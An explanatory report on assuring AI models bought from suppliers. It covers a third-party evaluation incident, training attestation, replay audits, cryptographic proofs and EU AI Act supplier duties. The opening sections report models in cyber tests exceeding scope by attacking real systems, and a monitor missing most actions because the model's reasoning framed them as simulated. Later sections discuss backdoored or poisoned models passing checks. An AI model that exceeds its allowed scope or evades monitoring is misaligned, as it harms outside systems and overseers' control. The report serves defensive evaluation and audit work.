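By default, a test should run in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model. The tester should verify this before every evaluation. Before the real test begins, it should also have the model look for weaknesses in the environment and try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. Some tests may need the internet, and for those Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds the test's limits.

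The tester should also confirm that the challenge can be solved. In at least two of the incidents, Claude had trouble reaching its simulated target and then turned to real ones. Prompts should state which systems the model may attack, and should phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies if someone leaves the connection open. A statement that there is no internet access would then be false, and the model may reason from it.

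Finally, testers should monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if the model exceeds its limits.

Anthropic's experiments show why the instructions and monitoring are not enough. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 mid-attack which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three steps earlier. The original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction at the beginning could lose its effect, though it might also keep the model from starting an attack. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen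 caught the behaviour reliably. Verifying the connection beforehand doesn't depend on how the model behaves or explains itself.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It had begun a company-wide security effort in April but had overlooked evaluations, especially those by third parties. It wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and did not try to divide the blame with Irregular. Anthropic chose a position that European law imposes on drug manufacturers. This is sensible because when two companies each count on the other to check, it can easily happen that neither does.

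One remaining gap is that Anthropic's published rules don't require a tester to send it a record of each check, so it could again be relying on a partner's word. It has promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors, which could include asking for those records or testing the connection itself at the start of each run.

OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, internet access, monitoring and incident reporting. Irregular plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers and to write a paper on good practice. As of early November, it had not announced a publication date.

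### The laboratory that did not check its instrument

Drug makers also hire outside testers, and one of them skipped a similar check. In June 2017 FDA sent a warning letter to Shandong Analysis and Test Center, a Chinese contract laboratory that used NMR to test heparin for OSCS. *Chinese Heparin Contamination Questions Return With New FDA Warning Letter* (Brennan, 2017) quotes FDA's findings. The laboratory had not routinely run a system suitability test, which shows whether the equipment works well enough to give valid results. When it did run one in December 2014, the equipment failed, and the laboratory did not investigate why or consider whether its earlier OSCS results were reliable.

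If an instrument can't detect OSCS, a contaminated sample looks clean, so a manufacturer could have followed every heparin-testing rule and still have relied on a worthless result. Irregular's missing check harmed outsiders instead of patients, but it may also have affected the results its customers paid for, because a model that spends hours on the real internet is no longer doing the exercise the developer wanted to score.

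Anthropic handled its failure better than the laboratory did. It went back through its earlier tests, then searched more widely when it found that the first search had missed some. It could do this because it had kept the transcripts. An analyst at the laboratory told inspectors that he deleted older data to make space for new data, and the laboratory's quality unit lacked basic controls to prevent changes to electronic records.

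The laboratory also failed to give FDA information about samples it had tested for a company that supplied heparin to the American market. FDA could at least ask for that information and publicly report that it had not received it. Outsiders judging Irregular mostly have to rely on what the firm and its customers choose to disclose. Woodward said of the August account that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader."

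### Paid partners and embedded evaluators

Irregular earns its income from the developers whose models it tests. Before Google's case became public, its technology chief, Omer Nevo, said that it had lost no clients over the incidents and that its relationships with them had become stronger, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026). Nevo also said that Irregular helps train models to be safer. If it then tests the same models, it is partly judging its own work, the kind of conflict EMA expects a drug auditor to declare.

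The developers depend on Irregular too. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) reports CNBC's assessment that only a few organisations can run advanced cybersecurity tests of AI models, among them Irregular, METR and Apollo Research. A developer that dislikes a testing firm's record has few alternatives, whereas a drug maker can usually find another laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with Irregular while they investigated.

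Since October 2026, some outside evaluators have instead worked inside the developers. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR also has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and any extension needs both sides' consent. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but the terms allow Anthropic to refuse an extension.

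OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations but pointed out that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Assessors receive some of the internal resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access.

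Apollo has published more detail about its terms. Six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

Apollo has less freedom to publish what employees tell it. Either OpenAI must formally attest to the information or Apollo must establish it independently. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, and no log shows it. If OpenAI declines to attest to this, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not the claim itself. Readers would know that something was missing, which they could not tell from Irregular's August post.

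The four assessors differ in their independence. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Developers with embedded evaluators will still need firms like Irregular to build and run the attack simulations, but the evaluators can make a developer examine its own records more carefully. While assembling material for METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed, and through them discovered the January incident.

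## Documents and signatures that travel with a model

Anthropic could trace its January incident because it had kept its own transcripts. A company that buys a trained model has no such records and must rely on what the supplier sends with the file, which can range from a typed description to a signed record of the training run. Even the best documents can accompany a harmful model, but stronger ones leave a dishonest supplier fewer ways to lie.

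### One fine-tuned model and its papers

Suppose an insurance company wants a model that answers questions about its policies. It gives a vendor 20,000 example answers. The vendor downloads an open-weight base model, fine-tunes it on the examples and delivers a file of weights.

The weakest document a vendor can send is a model card, a page describing the model, its training and its intended uses. It contains no hashes or signatures. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers write these cards by hand, so they are statements rather than evidence. The buyer can look for gaps in the card and test some of its claims, such as the model's accuracy. But if the vendor claimed to have trained the model on 20,000 examples and had used only half of them, the buyer would probably not notice.

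An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, including the base model, datasets, software libraries and licences, in a format that programs can read. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as standards for ordinary software. When a component turns out to be bad, as LAION-5B and LiteLLM did, a buyer with these lists can quickly find out which of its models contain it. The list may also include a hash of each component. The buyer can check a dataset's hash against its own copy of the data, and the base model's hash against the one its publisher posted. Anyone who handles an unsigned list can change it, and the vendor can leave a component out. One tool compiles these lists from a model's Hugging Face page, so it repeats whatever the publisher wrote there.

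The vendor can also sign the weights by applying its private key to the file's hash. The buyer uses the vendor's public key to check that the signature matches the file it received. If it does, nobody has swapped the file in transit, provided that the public key is really the vendor's and nobody has stolen the private one. The check would not detect a lie about how the vendor made the model, because the signature covers only the finished file.

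The strongest of these documents is an attestation of the training run. It lists the hashes of the base model, dataset, settings, software and resulting weights, and someone signs the whole list. The buyer checks that the dataset hash matches its own 20,000 examples, the base-model hash matches the publisher's, and the output hash matches the delivered file. But a vendor that signs its own record can list the right dataset and train on another, or add a few hundred examples of its own. The signature is stronger evidence if it comes from someone who observed the training and has no reason to lie. If the accusations against Delve are true, its customers had signatures from auditors who had not checked what they were signing.

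### AIBoMGen: a neutral platform that does the training

Vandendriessche and colleagues at Ghent University built a platform that runs the training itself and signs the record, so that nobody has to rely on the vendor's account. A developer uploads a model, a dataset and settings but cannot run its own code. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and records the software environment. It then hashes every input and output, writes a bill of materials and a linked attestation, and signs both. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signatures and compare a file with its recorded hash.

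The ban on custom code is essential. A developer who could run a script during training could falsify the record from inside. The researchers considered four kinds of attack:

| Attack | Defence | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading a model with hidden code, or malformed data | Safe loading, checks on structure, isolated containers | Code that the safe loader misses, and well-formed data that is poisoned or biased |
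| Changing the training process or avoiding the record | Containers with few privileges, a compulsory record for every job | An escape from the container, or a flaw in the platform's interface |
| Altering the model or its record afterwards | Hashes, signatures, and storage that only the platform can write to | Anything an attacker signs with a stolen platform key |
| Logging in as someone else | An outside login service | Stolen logins, since the platform has no alerts for suspicious activity |

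The study did not cover unknown flaws in the platform itself. The platform also relies on outside suppliers: it checks its containers for weaknesses with Trivy, the scanner through which attackers reached LiteLLM.

Producing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, however long the training lasted. That was about 3% of the total time for the shortest jobs (13.5 seconds) and under 0.2% for the longest (almost four minutes). These were small jobs run on a single PC, so the figures don't carry over directly to large models, which take longer to hash. A computer that hashes one gigabyte a second would need 26 minutes for the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3, which is still very little compared with the time it takes to train such a model.

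The restrictions on developers are a more serious drawback. The platform accepts only a few approved types of job, which classify or make predictions from tables and images, so the vendor in the example could not yet use it to fine-tune a language model. It signs everything with one key, and its record covers only training, not what happens to the model later. The researchers call the platform a proof of concept and suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a service.

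Special hardware could make it possible to relax the ban on custom code. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and that a remote buyer can trace this signature back to the chip's manufacturer. *PAL\*M* (2026) proposes using such hardware to attest to properties of large generative models. The buyer then has to trust the chip maker instead of a platform operator. Vandendriessche and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from Intel's versions of these sealed areas. The hardware also cannot verify the quality of the training data.

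### A gate that asks for evidence

A record is useful only if the buyer acts on it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic check that every outside component must pass before it enters a company's training, fine-tuning or deployment systems.

The supplier signs two sets of claims and ties them to the component's hash, so that nobody can attach one model's claims to another. Training claims cover the run's data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and timing. Release claims cover the file's identity and format, whether it contains code, the results of security scans and basic tests, and the permissions it needs.

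The gate checks each component's file format, verifies any signatures and scans for malicious code. For risky components, it can also use reports from security tools that monitor them as they run. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the component and records why. Admitted components still run with few permissions and limited network access, in case the gate missed a threat.

Tan and colleagues designed the gate for four threats: compromised software libraries, malicious files on model-hosting sites, forged or missing records, and models with backdoors. They don't assume that suppliers will provide signed records. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and requests a safer format or signed evidence of its origin. If the model contacts an unexpected address during a test load in an isolated environment,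 the gate blocks it. Drug makers also use quarantine, but for every delivery, whereas the gate quarantines only components whose evidence falls short.

The proposal is a four-page position paper with no measurements. The researchers plan to measure the delay at each stage, the false alarms on clean components, and how often staff ask for exceptions. The number of exceptions may determine whether the gate works. Few models come with signed training records today, so a strict gate would quarantine most models, and busy staff might get used to approving them without careful review. The planned coverage measure is generous because it counts an attack step as covered if any rule reacts to it, even if the gate then makes the wrong decision.

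Backdoors are the hardest of the four threats for the gate to catch. A supplier that had not noticed poison in its training data could sign an accurate and complete set of claims, and the model would probably pass.

### Why nobody can simply repeat the training

Rebuilding a program from its source code can reveal tampering, but the same check doesn't usually work for trained models, because of how computers round numbers.

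A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different totals for 100, 0.4 and 0.4, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip used for training, splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order in which it combines their results can vary between runs and between chips. The resulting rounding differences grow over millions of training steps, so even an honest repeat of a training run produces different weights and a different hash.

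A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a model with a backdoor. The model carries a valid attestation, and repeating the training would not expose the attack, because the results would differ even without one. They recommend repeating the steps that give identical results, such as preparing the data or converting the finished model to lower precision, and relying on attestation only for the training itself. The insurance company could do this cheaply. If its vendor delivered a lower-precision version of the model, the company could ask for the original weights, convert them itself and compare the hashes.

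Developers can also make training repeatable if they accept a large loss of speed. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gensyn did this for a 1.6-billion-parameter model. Gensyn's software performs every sum in a fixed order, draws the same random numbers on any machine, and presents the data in the same sequence however many GPUs share the work. The company published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a saved copy of the model every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches bit for bit.

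On the 48 GPUs that Gensyn used, training was about five times slower than with standard optimised software. The model saw about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model and did worse on benchmarks. Checking the whole run would mean replaying about 85,000 steps (roughly 400 billion tokens at 4.7 million a step). Volunteers who picked steps at random would need about a million replays to cover every one, so somebody would have to coordinate them. They would also rely on Gensyn's proprietary library for the arithmetic. A complete audit would show that Gensyn trained on the data it published, but that data could still be poisoned.

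*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) avoids slowing down training. It describes how several generations of NVIDIA GPUs round and order their sums, and uses this to reproduce the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Matrix multiplication is most of the work in training but not all of it, so this method would be only part of a future audit.

### Replaying part of a fine-tuning run

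Fine-tuning is short enough for an auditor to repeat a useful share of it. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a procedure for a buyer that doesn't trust its vendor.

The vendor and the auditor first agree on the base model, the data and the settings. During training, the vendor computes a hash of each step's record and regularly saves a checkpoint with everything needed to resume from that point. After the last step, it sends the auditor a seal, a hash that covers all the records in order. The auditor draws random steps to check only after receiving the seal, because a vendor that knew the choice in advance could do those steps honestly and cheat on the rest. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, repeats the training from there and compares the results bit for bit.

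If k of N steps are false and the auditor draws s of them, the chance of drawing at least one false step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. With 200 steps and ten draws, the chance is 5% for one false step, 23% for five and 41% for ten. The real chance of detection can be higher, because the auditor also repeats the steps between the checkpoint and the target.

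Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by drawing more often from steps with unusual figures. When the vendor had changed the learning rate, which controls how strongly each step alters the weights, the audit took 49% less time in one case and 67% less in another for the same chance of drawing a false step. But it took 38% longer when the vendor had skipped updates, which left no unusual figures. The researchers set the number of draws using knowledge of where the false steps were, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

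The whole procedure was also tested on a model with 7 billion parameters, with three deviations planted in a run of 100 steps. A random audit caught one of them, a false report of how much a step had changed the weights. Training had taken about six minutes, and the audit took less than two and a half. The vendor also has to train more slowly, because the settings that make exact replay possible slowed the training of such a model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts. Recording and hashing added less than 1%.

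The auditor needs the same type of GPU and software as the vendor, and access to the weights and data. That is reasonable for the insurance company, which supplied the data and is paying for the weights, but a base-model developer would probably refuse to give that access. The procedure also doesn't cover harmful data that was in the agreed dataset from the start.

### What cryptographic proofs can do so far

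A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for that access. It is a short piece of data that lets a checker verify that someone performed a computation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. In principle, a vendor could prove that it followed the agreed procedure on the agreed data without showing anyone the weights.

*VeriLoRA* (2025) presents a system that does this for fine-tuning with a small adapter. On one high-end GPU, proving a training step on a single example took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. The cryptographic commitments, which fix the private values in advance, took another 156 to 554 seconds. If every example took this long in total, one pass through the insurance company's 20,000 examples would take between 64 and 186 days. The vendor could divide the work among many GPUs, but it would still cost far more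 than the fine-tuning. Checking takes under four seconds a step.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove a finished large language model's test score because they consider proving its full training computationally impractical. The developer first commits to the model's weights, in effect by publishing a fingerprint that doesn't reveal them. The auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves what score the committed weights achieve. Because the auditor chooses the questions after the commitment, the developer can't train the model to pass them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times come from tests of separate operations, not from a complete audit of a working product.

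This would help a buyer that can't see a closed model's weights but wants more than the developer's word for a test result. It doesn't show how the developer trained the model, and a backdoor would stay hidden unless the auditor's questions happened to contain the trigger. The proof also applies to a rounded copy of the weights, and the buyer would need separate evidence that the developer serves the model it committed to.

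Exact replay is currently practical for buyers to use on some fine-tuning, and proofs of a finished model's scores are becoming practical. For the pretraining of a frontier model, buyers still depend on attestation, and therefore on whoever signs it.

### What suppliers must hand over under the EU AI Act

Few suppliers volunteer such records, and the EU's AI Act requires only some of the information in them. The Act places most duties on the "provider", the company that puts an AI system or model on the market under its own name. The definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* includes a company that has someone else develop the system or model. The insurance company is therefore the provider if it puts the finished system into service under its own name, even though the vendor did all the training.

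Article 25 of the EU AI Act concerns high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or price life and health insurance. A company also becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Under paragraph 4, anyone who supplies a component or service for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on what information and technical access to give it, as CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains. *Recital 88*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, mentions training, retraining, testing and evaluation, so the duty extends to fine-tuning vendors and testing firms. The written agreement resembles the quality agreement in drug law, but Article 25 doesn't require the provider to visit the supplier.

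Paragraph 4 exempts suppliers that publish tools and components, other than general-purpose models, under a free and open-source licence. The maintainers of a library like LiteLLM would therefore have no obligation to a provider under this paragraph for the free package.

These duties do not yet apply to most systems. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them for stand-alone systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission had proposed 2 December 2027 as the latest starting date for those systems.

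The original Act also set no specific fine for a supplier that broke the duty in Article 25(4). In April 2026, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional deal to make breaches punishable and to extend the duty to cooperate to providers of general-purpose models. The terms could change, so a buyer should check the amended Article 25.

### Base models, open-source exceptions and the one-third rule

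Article 53 covers general-purpose models, whether or not anyone uses them in a high-risk system. It has applied since August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The provider must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. This must include the model's architecture and size, its licence and acceptable uses, and the type of training data, where it came from and how the provider selected it. The provider must also keep more detailed documentation for the authorities, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

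Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, but not from the copyright policy or the public summary. To qualify, they must publish the weights, architecture and instructions for use under a licence that allows anyone to use, change and share the model. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission ruled out licences that restrict use above a certain number of users, but accepted a requirement to give credit. Kimi K2.5's licence has both a size threshold and a credit requirement, since it requires very large users to display the model's name.

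The exemption is convenient for developers who share their work, but a company that builds on an exempt model may receive the complete weights with little explanation of where the training data came from.

Under the guidelines' rough test, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10^23 operations, the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models, or a third of 10^25 if the original has systemic risk. The new provider has to document only its own changes.

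Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this limit. For a given model, training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so token counts give an approximate comparison. If the insurance company's examples average 500 tokens, they contain 10 million in total. A base model might have been trained on 15 trillion, or 1.5 million times as many. The vendor therefore doesn't become a model provider, and Article 53 doesn't require anyone to document the fine-tuning, although even a small dataset can change a model's behaviour considerably. Unless the system is high-risk, the buyer will get only the information it negotiates.

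Cursor is one of the few companies that would exceed the threshold. By its own account, it used about three times as much computing on Composer 2 as Moonshot used on the base model, which is nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers the model in the EU, it would presumably be a provider with its own duties under Article 53.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, also from July 2025, gives developers a standard form for this documentation. Developers use it to record the names and versions of any models they modified to make theirs, and to provide evidence of their model's authenticity, such as a hash. A developer in Cursor's position that had signed the code would have had to record the name Kimi K2.5 from the beginning. Signatories also promise to answer reasonable requests for further information from companies that build on their models, normally within 14 days.

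### Who answers for missing or false information

The provider of a high-risk system remains answerable to the regulator for the finished system even if a supplier leaves something out. A contract can make the supplier pay for the consequences, but it generally doesn't change whom the regulator pursues, according to agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 25 value chain responsibilities guide*. But if a company only puts its name on someone else's system, the Act allows the two companies to divide the obligations differently by contract, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*.

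The provider of a general-purpose model is accountable to the Commission for the documentation it must supply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers for violations that include giving it false or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine does not compensate a customer that relied on the documentation, so the customer still needs a contract in which the supplier guarantees that its statements are true.

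People injured by a defective system have a separate claim under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They can claim against the maker of the finished product and, if a component was defective, against the component's maker. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, so if such a component causes the harm, the company that built it into a product may have to pay alone. The directive doesn't cover a business customer's lost profits.

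In all these disputes, somebody has to show who made the false statement. Unlike the glycerin certificate in the Panama case, a signed training record can't be altered by a trader without invalidating the signature. The trader could replace the record with its own, but a buyer whose contract required the original maker's signature would see that the signature was missing before accepting the model.
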